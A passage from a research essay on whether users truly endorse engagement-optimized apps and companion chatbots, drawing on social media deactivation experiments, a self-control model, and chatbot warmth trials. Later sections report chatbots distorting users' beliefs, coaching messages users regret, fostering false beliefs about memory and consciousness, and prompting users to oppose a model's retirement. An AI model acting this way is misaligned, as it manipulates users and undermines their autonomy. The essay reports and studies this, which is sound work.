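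A person can use an app she would prefer nobody had, even without any habit or craving. Suppose the evening reader values her evenings at 8 if nobody she knows uses the video app. If all her friends use it, she values them at 5 with the app and at 3 with a novel, because after reading she can't follow the next day's conversation. She installs the app, but would still prefer that nobody had it. She has full self-control and makes no mistake about the facts, and her preferences needn't have changed, because her friends' use of the app is enough to change her choice.

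A user could truthfully say she was glad to have an app because she preferred having it to being left out. A company could strengthen that preference by making it more unpleasant to be left out. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark Android users' messages on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't own one.

Critics of engagement optimization often overlook this failure of endorsement because they look for people who can't stop. Defenders of later endorsement can partly solve the problem. The students could tell the two alternatives apart and answered differently about each, so a test that asked about both would have revealed the trap.

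Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when others were leaving too, down from $55. If they used it only to avoid being left out, the price should have fallen close to zero. Part of the reason it didn't may be that students have friends elsewhere and trends continue outside their university. The researchers also suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few who still have access. An agreement to quit together would be fragile, because each student would still have a reason to go back.

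The answers also changed with the question. Although 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week switch-off on campus, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, more preferred a world without the platform (57 percent) than would have paid for the switch-off (46 percent). A month's break shared with friends may appeal to people who would miss TikTok if it vanished, but this doesn't explain the Instagram answers. Any exact figure for how many users are trapped is therefore uncertain.

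Other products can trap people in the same way as feeds. In a separate survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44 percent of people who owned a luxury brand's products would prefer to live in a world without the brand. Sunstein later joined Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues in writing *Non-User Externalities* (2026), which reports new survey evidence from 25 product markets and concludes that products commonly impose this kind of harm on people who don't use them. A product can create such a trap without engagement optimization, though optimization may deepen it by drawing in more of a person's friends.

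### The same answers from different histories

A single survey can't show how people came to want what they want. Suppose two people both rate their wanting at 4 out of 5 and their liking at 3. One began with a liking of 5 and has slowly grown bored, but still feels the urge to look. The other began with a liking of 1 and acquired a taste for the videos through exposure. They would look identical in Wadsley and Ihssen's data, although only the first resembles the drug users in Robinson and Berridge's theory.

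It is also unclear whether frequent checking strengthens wanting or people who feel strong urges check more from the start. File and colleagues did not record how long participants had been doing the activities they overdid, so they could not compare newcomers with people who had been doing them for years.

Comparing feeds at one moment also doesn't show whether the ranked feed has already changed what users want. If it had led someone to enjoy angry political posts, she would tell Milli and colleagues that she wanted to see them, and the algorithm would score well because it had changed her preferences.

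Researchers can detect change if they assign feeds at random and follow people for long enough. In the seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed users' political opinions but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. Some attitudes may therefore change within weeks while more settled ones do not, which is a reason to measure both when testing whether a feed has changed what people approve of.

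The students' answers about TikTok are also limited because no mass switch-off ever took place. The researchers had promised one only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a switch-off at 45 percent on average, so most probably took the choice seriously. But they were still predicting how a month without the platform would feel. They might have found it lonelier than they expected, or realized by the second week that they weren't missing much. Experiments that pay people to stay off an app can test such predictions, at least for someone who leaves while others stay.

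## Whether endorsement survives a break from social media

If the evening reader approves of her videos only because she watches them every night, her approval should weaken when she stops, but it should survive a few weeks without the app if it rests on what she knows about her evenings. Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to stay off social media for a while. In the most detailed of these experiments, most people said the break had been good for them. Most also went back to social media, although they put a slightly lower price on it than before.

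### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. As in the TikTok experiment, the method gave people no reason to exaggerate. Sixty-one percent named a price below $102. The researchers randomly chose some of these people, paid them $102 to deactivate for the four weeks, and offered the rest nothing. Everyone, paid or not, deactivated for one day.

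The recruitment ads mentioned a study of internet browsing and an easy $30, but not a break from Facebook. The researchers accepted only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. They checked the paid group's profile pages about four times a day, and compliance was above 90 percent.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People said they spent more time watching television alone, doing other things alone, and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues became less polarized. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. On a seven-point happiness scale, for example, they scored 0.12 points higher than the control group's average of 4.47.

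People reported these gains when they looked back over the month. The researchers also sent daily text messages asking how happy people felt at that moment, and the answers showed no significant improvement. The break may have changed how people summed up their lives more than how they felt from hour to hour, or the effect may have been too small for the text messages to detect.

About 80 percent of the paid group thought the break had been good for them, and the most common answer was the strongest agreement on the scale. One participant wrote, "I've been reading books and playing the piano," which they had done daily "until the phone took over". Another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt "very cut off from people that I like". The paid group was slightly less convinced than the control group that people who cut down on Facebook would soon stop missing it. They also wrote more about both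 the good and bad effects of Facebook.

Most people in the paid group returned to Facebook. One week after the experiment, 11 percent of them still had deactivated accounts, compared with 3 percent of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 and 2.5 percent. About a month after the experiment, the paid group reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes a day (23 percent) less than the control group. But among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the difference was 8 percent and could have been due to chance.

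Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found a similar gap between reported and recorded use. They had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported much less use than the one-day group, but the logs that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. After a break, people may believe they have cut their use when they haven't.

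### The price of leaving again

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether the break changed how much people valued Facebook. They asked both groups how much they would have to be paid to stay off Facebook for the four weeks after the experiment. They asked once at the start, just after people had learned whether they would be paid for the first four weeks, and again when those weeks were over. Someone who had correctly predicted how the break would affect her should have named the same price both times, unless something else had changed.

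The control group's price rose, partly because some people wanted Facebook over Thanksgiving and had not thought of that in October. The paid group's price fell. The researchers compared the two changes:

effect of the break = change in the paid group's price − change in the control group's price

The drop was $14 to $18, or about 14 percent of the paid group's initial asking price. The true effect may be smaller. The paid group's first price for the later weeks was surprisingly high, apparently because they took the $102 offer they had just seen as a guide. If that offer influenced them less a month later, their price would have fallen somewhat even if the break had changed nothing.

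In the abstract of their first draft, from January 2019, Allcott and colleagues called any overvaluation of Facebook "likely minor" next to the large benefits it generates. In the abstract published in 2020, they wrote instead that traditional measures "may overstate consumer surplus", which is the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The value people put on Facebook fell by 14 percent after a month away, which fits either description. It means that they had overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, but also that they still valued it at about six sevenths of their original figure.

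But a price measures how much people want access, which is different from endorsement. A smoker might demand a lot of money to give up cigarettes for a month and still wish he had never started. The 80 percent figure is closer to a measure of endorsement, but it measures approval of the break, and someone can be glad of a month off without disapproving of their use during the rest of the year. Allcott and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether the survey answers or the prices are the better guide to people's welfare.

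### Payments and time limits

People might go back to an app because past use has made them want it more, or because they can't stick to their own plans. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. They averaged 153 minutes a day on the apps the study counted, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

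For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of the apps, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

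Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting back early would have made it easier to earn them, yet they reduced their use by only about five minutes a day. They seem to have understood that using the apps now would make them want the apps more later, but they hardly acted on it.

The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Any change took effect the next day, and most people could override a limit only after a delay, if at all. Nobody paid them to set limits, but access to the tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. In the last three weeks, 78 percent still had limits strict enough to have restricted their original use. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, and a fifth gave up more than $10.

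Paying for limits is stronger evidence of disapproval than calling oneself addicted. Robert Sugden, who doubted that self-control problems were as common as surveys suggest, wanted to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. By that measure, how common the problems appear depends heavily on who offers the tool. Only 5 percent of the original sample already used an app to limit their phone use, but most people adopted limits when the researchers guided them through the setup.

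People also approved of the limits both before and after they took effect. They chose them in advance and could have abandoned them at any time in the weeks that followed, but only about 4 percent opted out permanently. However, roughly half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

### How the model reaches 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps. The estimate comes from a model in which habit formation and temptation both influence use. Economists define habit formation more broadly than psychologists do, as any process by which past use increases present demand. It therefore includes acquired tastes as well as learned associations, such as between sitting on the sofa and using the phone. Temptation makes people use an app more than they would have chosen to in advance.

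In the simpler of the model's two versions, a person's use in each three-week period depends on a stock of past use, called the habit stock:

use = a + λ × habit stock + (γ − price) / b

next habit stock = ρ × (habit stock + use)

Here a is the person's underlying demand, λ is the strength of habit, and γ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. The rate at which the value of an extra hour falls as use rises is b, and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next period.

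The payments set a price of $2.50 an hour, which reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so b is about 2.50 / 0.93 = 2.68.

The reductions in use that remained after the payments stopped also measure the strength of habit. The price was back to zero and temptation was the same as before, so in the model any remaining reduction must come from a smaller habit stock. Reductions of 56, then 19, then 12 minutes a day give a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15. With these values, an hour less each day in one period leads to about 20 minutes less each day in the next.

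The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation and changed nothing else, so they attribute the whole reduction to temptation. That makes γ, the strength of temptation, about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

Temptation and habit strengthen each other, because every extra minute spent today adds to the habit stock and so increases use tomorrow. Once use has settled at a steady level, the habit stock equals ρ / (1 − ρ) times use, and the full effect of temptation is

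24.3 / (1 − λρ / (1 − ρ)) ≈ 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 percent of 153 minutes. The model can also predict what people would do with only one of the two influences, or with neither:

| Influences on use | Minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Habit and temptation | 153 |
| Habit only | 105 |
| Temptation only | 78 |
| Neither | 54 |

The researchers observed only about half of the 48 minutes directly, in the effect of the limits. The other half comes from how the model combines the limits with habit. In the model, the limits should reduce use by more and more as the habit stock shrinks, but in the experiment their effect weakened slightly over the twelve weeks. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers who were not typical of American adults. Most of the alternative assumptions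 the researchers tried made the estimate larger.

People vary widely around the average. According to the policy brief *Digital addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than an hour for 32 percent.

People do not necessarily endorse the other 69 percent. The model's standard is what a person would choose in advance, with whatever tastes she has by then. If a feed has given the evening reader a taste for videos, and she now plans her evenings around them, those hours count in the model as habit, not as a failure of self-control. The economists stress that habit formation is not irrational in itself and may reflect learning that benefits people.

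To judge whether such a habit is good for someone, the researchers would need to know how past use directly affects her well-being. Their full model has a term for this, φ, but the experiment can't measure it, so they don't attempt a complete account of welfare. They note that after a longer period of reduced use, people might find more peace of mind or regret losing touch with friends. The 31 percent therefore concerns people who use an app more than they planned to, and doesn't help judge whether the habit is good for someone whose plans the app has changed.

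### Small effects in large trials

The largest experiment on breaks took place before the 2020 American presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to deactivate for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the independent academics made the final decisions about the analysis and the text.

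The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The average improvement across the two platforms is about as large as if 3.8 percent of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

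Phone records from some of the participants help explain why the effects were small. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. In 2018, when researchers relied on self-reports, much more of the saved time seemed to go to offline activities. For most people, then, taking a break from one platform largely compares it with other platforms, not with life offline. If the evening reader gave up her video app for six weeks, she might spend the hour on YouTube instead of returning to her novels.

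Smaller trials have produced larger and less consistent results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants in total and found that depressive symptoms improved by 0.25 standard deviations. But *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2023) describes several trials that found no benefit. In one, people who stayed off social media for up to four weeks reported the same daily well-being as people who kept using it. In another, students limited themselves to ten minutes a day for nine weeks and felt no better.

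In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT users, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Participants also reported seeing more people in person, but their emotional state did not detectably change. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for work and had no feed to miss, but some said they had started asking friends and colleagues the questions they used to ask the chatbot.

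### Breaks without craving

Wadsley and Ihssen asked 51 students at Durham University to stay off social media for a week. The students reported no increase in craving, although an increase would be expected if feeds made people want them the way a drug can. In the laboratory, they worked no harder for access to social media at the end of the week than at the start, and they were no quicker to approach its logos. Their negative moods, positive moods and boredom all decreased somewhat. Students with more symptoms of problematic use reacted no differently.

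Wadsley told the magazine Nautilus, in *Social Media Is Not Heroin* (2023), that excessive use may be better described as a habit. His experiment supports this only weakly, because it had no control group and its results on mood come from 35 students. Other researchers have found the opposite. In a study that Wadsley and Ihssen cite, craving and boredom increased during a week's abstinence, and about 60 percent of participants lapsed at least once. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* describes a review in which people who took breaks were more satisfied with their lives but were also more bored and craved social media.

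The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) gives stronger evidence of habit. In its experiment, 269 adolescents aged 13 to 17 used their phones as usual for two weeks, then spent four weeks with one of three small obstacles. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app, another had to enter how long they planned to stay, and the third had to reflect on their reasons and feelings every fifth time they opened one.

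Waiting reduced use by 36 percent and planning reduced it by 31 percent, while reflection made little difference. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, another analysis of the same experiment, puts the first two reductions at 38.0 and 33.8 percent. It also reports that the adolescents tried to open the apps less often and, when a prompt appeared, were much more likely to give up. The experiment had no group without an obstacle, but the reflection group partly serves as a control. Its use barely changed, so the season or the knowledge of being observed can't easily explain the reductions in the other two groups.

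A person who gives up on checking social media because of a six-second wait can't have wanted to very badly. That fits a habit better than a craving, which would outlast the wait.

The adolescents' satisfaction with social media stayed the same, as did their well-being and their sense of connection to others. Their approval therefore didn't depend on the third of their use that disappeared, and the lost sessions seem to have added little that they valued. This result challenges both companies that treat every visit as a sign of approval and anyone who expects approval to collapse when the habit is disrupted. But a question about overall satisfaction may be too general to detect a change over four weeks.

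### Is a break neutral ground?

Someone who has spent a month away from social media isn't necessarily an impartial judge of her earlier life, but randomized breaks do have an advantage over surveys. The group that takes a break and the group that doesn't are alike at the start, so the break explains any systematic difference at the end. Dana Howard wanted to compare how a person would feel in each of two futures. Nobody can live both, but a randomized experiment approximates the comparison by sending similar people into each.

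The experiment doesn't show which group judges better. Over the four weeks, people who had left Facebook lowered the payment they wanted for staying away longer, while people who had stayed raised theirs. Those who had left may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected. Or their tastes may have changed because a weaker habit had reduced their demand for it. Learning would be a reason to prefer their later judgment. But if their tastes changed, the break was itself a preference shift, and their new judgment has no more authority than the old one. For this reason, Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the price before the break or the one after it matters more for welfare.

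The 80 percent who were glad of the break raise the same problem as the evening reader. They approved of a change after it had happened, by standards that the change may have affected. Critics who discount the evening reader's approval because the app helped produce it would need a further reason to accept the approval of people who took the break.

A feed optimized for return visits may favour changes that users come to approve of, whereas nobody has tuned a four-week break to bring people back. This is one good reason to treat approval of those changes differently from approval of a break. Users may still be wrong to approve of a break, but their approval is less likely to be a product of selection.

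Researchers could also separate learning from a change of taste by asking people again after they return to social media. Someone who learned that she was wasting her evenings should still think so after a month of renewed use. If the break only weakened her taste for social media, her old opinion should return along with the habit. The test is imperfect because people forget what they have learned, and a new routine can also last. Zhao and colleagues questioned people two weeks after they regained access to AI assistants and found that they were still less lonely, but didn't ask whether they approved of how they had used the assistants before.

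No length of break is clearly right. According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, strong cue-triggered wanting can persist for years after a person gives up a drug. If feeds have a similar effect, a month is too short for the wanting to fade. After several years, though, a former user may have forgotten what she enjoyed about the videos.

Quitting also differs from never having started. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, imagines a teenager whose years on social media have taught her to compare herself constantly with other people. Three weeks off may do little to change that. Felton is writing about mental health, but the point also applies to approval. After a month without videos, the evening reader would still have the standards she acquired over a year of watching and would still be out of practice at reading. If she still approved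 of the videos, that would be evidence that her approval does not depend on nightly repetition, but it would not show that she would have approved of them if the app had never changed her.

Who took part also limits what these experiments can show. The 2018 experiment left out the 39 percent of people who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, who probably include many of its most devoted users. In the 2020 experiment, fewer than one percent of the people Meta invited completed the study. The people who refused might get more out of the platform, so their approval might survive a break better, or they might find it hardest to stop. Within the 2018 sample, people who had asked for more money did not respond to the break in a consistently different way. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody in the paid group had asked for more than the researchers offered.

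Finally, everyone who took these breaks had friends who stayed on the platforms. Felton distinguishes a local intervention, in which one person quits, from a global one, which changes what everyone around her does. Someone who quits alone may miss invitations and jokes, so a break could make a platform look more valuable than it would be if her friends had left too. He recommends trials that randomize whole groups, such as schools, instead of individuals. Until researchers use such trials to measure approval, a break can show at most whether the evening reader endorses watching videos in a world where her friends watch them. She could sincerely endorse it both before and after a month away and still prefer that nobody had the app, as many of the students who used TikTok did.

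## What companion chatbots add to the evidence

Experiments on breaks from social media start with people whose wants may already have changed. Many people have never used a chatbot for company, so researchers can record what they want beforehand, randomly assign them to different versions of a chatbot and watch any attachment develop. Companies have also withdrawn companion chatbots that users were attached to, and some of those users explained publicly why they wanted them back.

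If attachment to a chatbot supports the endorsement test, people who grow attached should generally keep enjoying the chatbot and get something from it that they already valued. If attachment undermines the test, their attachment should grow even when their enjoyment fades and their lives don't improve.

### Five degrees of warmth

The most detailed evidence comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it in a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

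The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. At its warmest, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. At its coldest, it was formal and impersonal. To control this, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers v that they added to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text:

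steered activation = original activation + λ × v

To find v, they collected pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They then set λ, the strength of the steering, to each of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model barely changed. People in the trials therefore couldn't easily change the chatbot style they were assigned. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British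 politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Nobody had trained this chatbot for engagement, but the trials are still relevant to engagement optimization. People found the warm versions more engaging from the first day, so training for engagement could easily favour warmth. Commercial models are also getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28.

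### Less appealing but harder to leave

The researchers measured liking by asking participants to rate, after each conversation, how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking participants every Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They called this second measure separation distress. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

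| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Trend over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Warm fell 0.17 per session, cold rose 0.19 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No difference in trend |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell 1.7 per week over all versions |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 | Rose 1.9 per week over all versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

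The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Although people still preferred them at the end, a company relying on first-day ratings would have overestimated their lasting advantage almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train chatbots on ratings of single conversations.

With warmer versions, sadness at parting rose somewhat faster and the feeling of being understood fell faster. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than with the warmest version, which put some people off.

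Among these studies, the result for future companionship comes closest to showing a preference shift. The researchers asked people about it beforehand, assigned the chatbots at random and found a difference afterwards. A single session had no detectable effect a month later, so repeated conversations seem to matter. However, participants in the main trial were predicting their own behaviour when they answered on its last day. Nobody checked whether the difference lasted or whether they went on to look for a companion.

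Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation slightly more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected a benefit as large as the 0.06 that people gained from six weeks off Facebook.

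People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people in a separate trial who had used the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect that the personal conversations took up time without doing harm. The comparison with one-time users is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

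### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. The table gives the percentage of participants with each combination.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45.2 | 23.0 |
| Sadness at parting fell | 13.8 | 18.1 |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23.0 percent who grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less. Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction would predict this pattern. But almost twice as many grew sadder at parting and liked the chatbot more, as they might with a new friend.

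The 23 percent is also no larger than chance would produce. Sadness rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two trends were unrelated, both would occur in about 28 percent of people (0.682 × 0.411). The actual figure is lower because wanting and liking tended to move in the same direction. The classification also used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counted the same as one who came to find the chatbot tedious.

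The comparison between versions is better evidence of a split. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, there was one more. Warmth therefore seems to produce the pattern in some people, though most users of warm chatbots don't show it.

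Sadness at parting is also a doubtful measure of wanting, because a person can be sad that conversations are over simply because they were good. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the statement meant something different because the conversations were ending permanently. The rise may partly reflect how people react to losing something, even if they felt no stronger urge to use it beforehand.

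The researchers included a test that didn't rely on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44 percent did it. They rated their sadness at parting at 66 on average, compared with 36 for those who left. But people said goodbye to the cold versions about as often as to the warm ones, so some may just have been polite.

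### Approving of a misleading answer

Outside experiments, companies often learn what users approve of from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how such ratings relate to conversations with Claude that could leave users worse off by their own standards. Claude is Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, but some people treat it as a therapist or romantic partner.

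Researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over decisions that should express her values. They had other Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Among conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds.

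In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values.

The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings. They describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it, and some said, "It wasn't me." Others may have felt the same regret but never returned to the conversation to say so.

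Most users who had adopted false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, kept believing them. They resemble Bob, the man in Carroll and colleagues' model whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist, because their approval of the change came with the belief. Their endorsement may last only until they discover the mistake. A user who sends a message in someone else's words can quickly find out that it was a bad idea, but a user who believes in a conspiracy may never find out that it is false.

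A rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings are also not typical of all users. Still, if users had noticed and disliked being misled, ratings should have been lower, not higher.

Training on approval needn't make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected the answers the preference model scored highest. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

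Companion chatbots can also give people false beliefs about the companion itself. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, half the participants had a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Even in this group, people with warm versions rated the chatbot 13 points higher for seeming to remember. Warm versions also raised people's belief that AI systems are conscious by about 5 points, though most still doubted it. If someone values her companion because she thinks it remembers her, and it doesn't, her endorsement is based on a mistake. Both sides of the dispute can discount that endorsement, whatever they think about changed preferences.

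### Three weeks with Replika, a year with Character.AI

Ordinary companion apps don't necessarily create lasting desires. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the popular companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

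Among participants who answered a survey four weeks after the study ended, 62 percent of the word-game players said they had continued playing, but only 22 percent of the Replika users said they had continued chatting. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly hook whoever tries them. But the participants used Replika because the researchers paid them to, and people who seek out a companion themselves may respond differently.

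The same trial gives a reason to be careful with users' own accounts of what a companion has done for them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social interactions and relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. Yet seeing it as humanlike had no detectable link with their scores on an 18-item scale of social health, which covered topics such as friendships and sense of belonging. The trial may have missed small improvements, since only 78 people in the Replika group completed it. Or people who think of a chatbot as a friend may assume it has helped them as a friend would.

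Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who mentioned companionship when describing their relationship with the chatbots rose from 173 to 217.

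People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later, even after the researchers accounted for how people initially used them. This is consistent with chatbot use increasing the desire for chatbot companionship. But the researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots more or less, and some people may have been growing lonelier for other reasons.

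Users who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being on average, and Zhang and colleagues trace much of the link to time with other people. Each standard deviation of engagement went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small association of about −0.02. They measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they can't tell whether using chatbots reduced people's time with others or spending less time with others led people to use chatbots.

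If chatbots do reduce time with friends, most users could probably object to the loss using standards they already held. But these users are not typical, since only 37 percent returned for the second survey, and those who were less happy at the start were more likely to return.

### When companies take a companion away

Unlike people who agreed to take paid breaks from Facebook, Replika's users had no choice in 2023 when the company behind the app removed erotic roleplay, partly because of worries about children. Roughly half the app's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Companions that used to take part in the roleplay now said "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

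Many users reacted as if a partner had rejected them or died. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes one reaction: "It's hurting like hell." *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper which found that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of posts on a Replika forum, a fivefold increase but still a small share. After the outcry, the company restored some of the features for paying users.

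OpenAI caused a similar reaction on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back within days. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

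Users protested on X under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks. One user had named his companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, described the model as a partner whose ideas had often helped.

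*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In about 23,000 of them, users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Percentage of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 36.7 |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 30.6 |
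| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2 |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2 |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4 |

These posts record what attached users said they valued, but they can't show how most users felt. Anyone relieved to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, at an average of almost ten posts each, and a smaller version of GPT-4o sorted Wu's posts into categories.

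Some of that value may have been easier to replace than users thought. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. Part of the relationship may therefore come from the user. But this finding concerns perception, and someone may see two companions similarly while loving only one.

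The two reversals are also a small example of selection by endorsement. Both companies brought something back because users fought for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized to be emotionally attuned to its users can lead them to oppose its retirement. The selection was weak, though, since OpenAI still retired GPT-4o six months later.

### Whether grief is a form of approval

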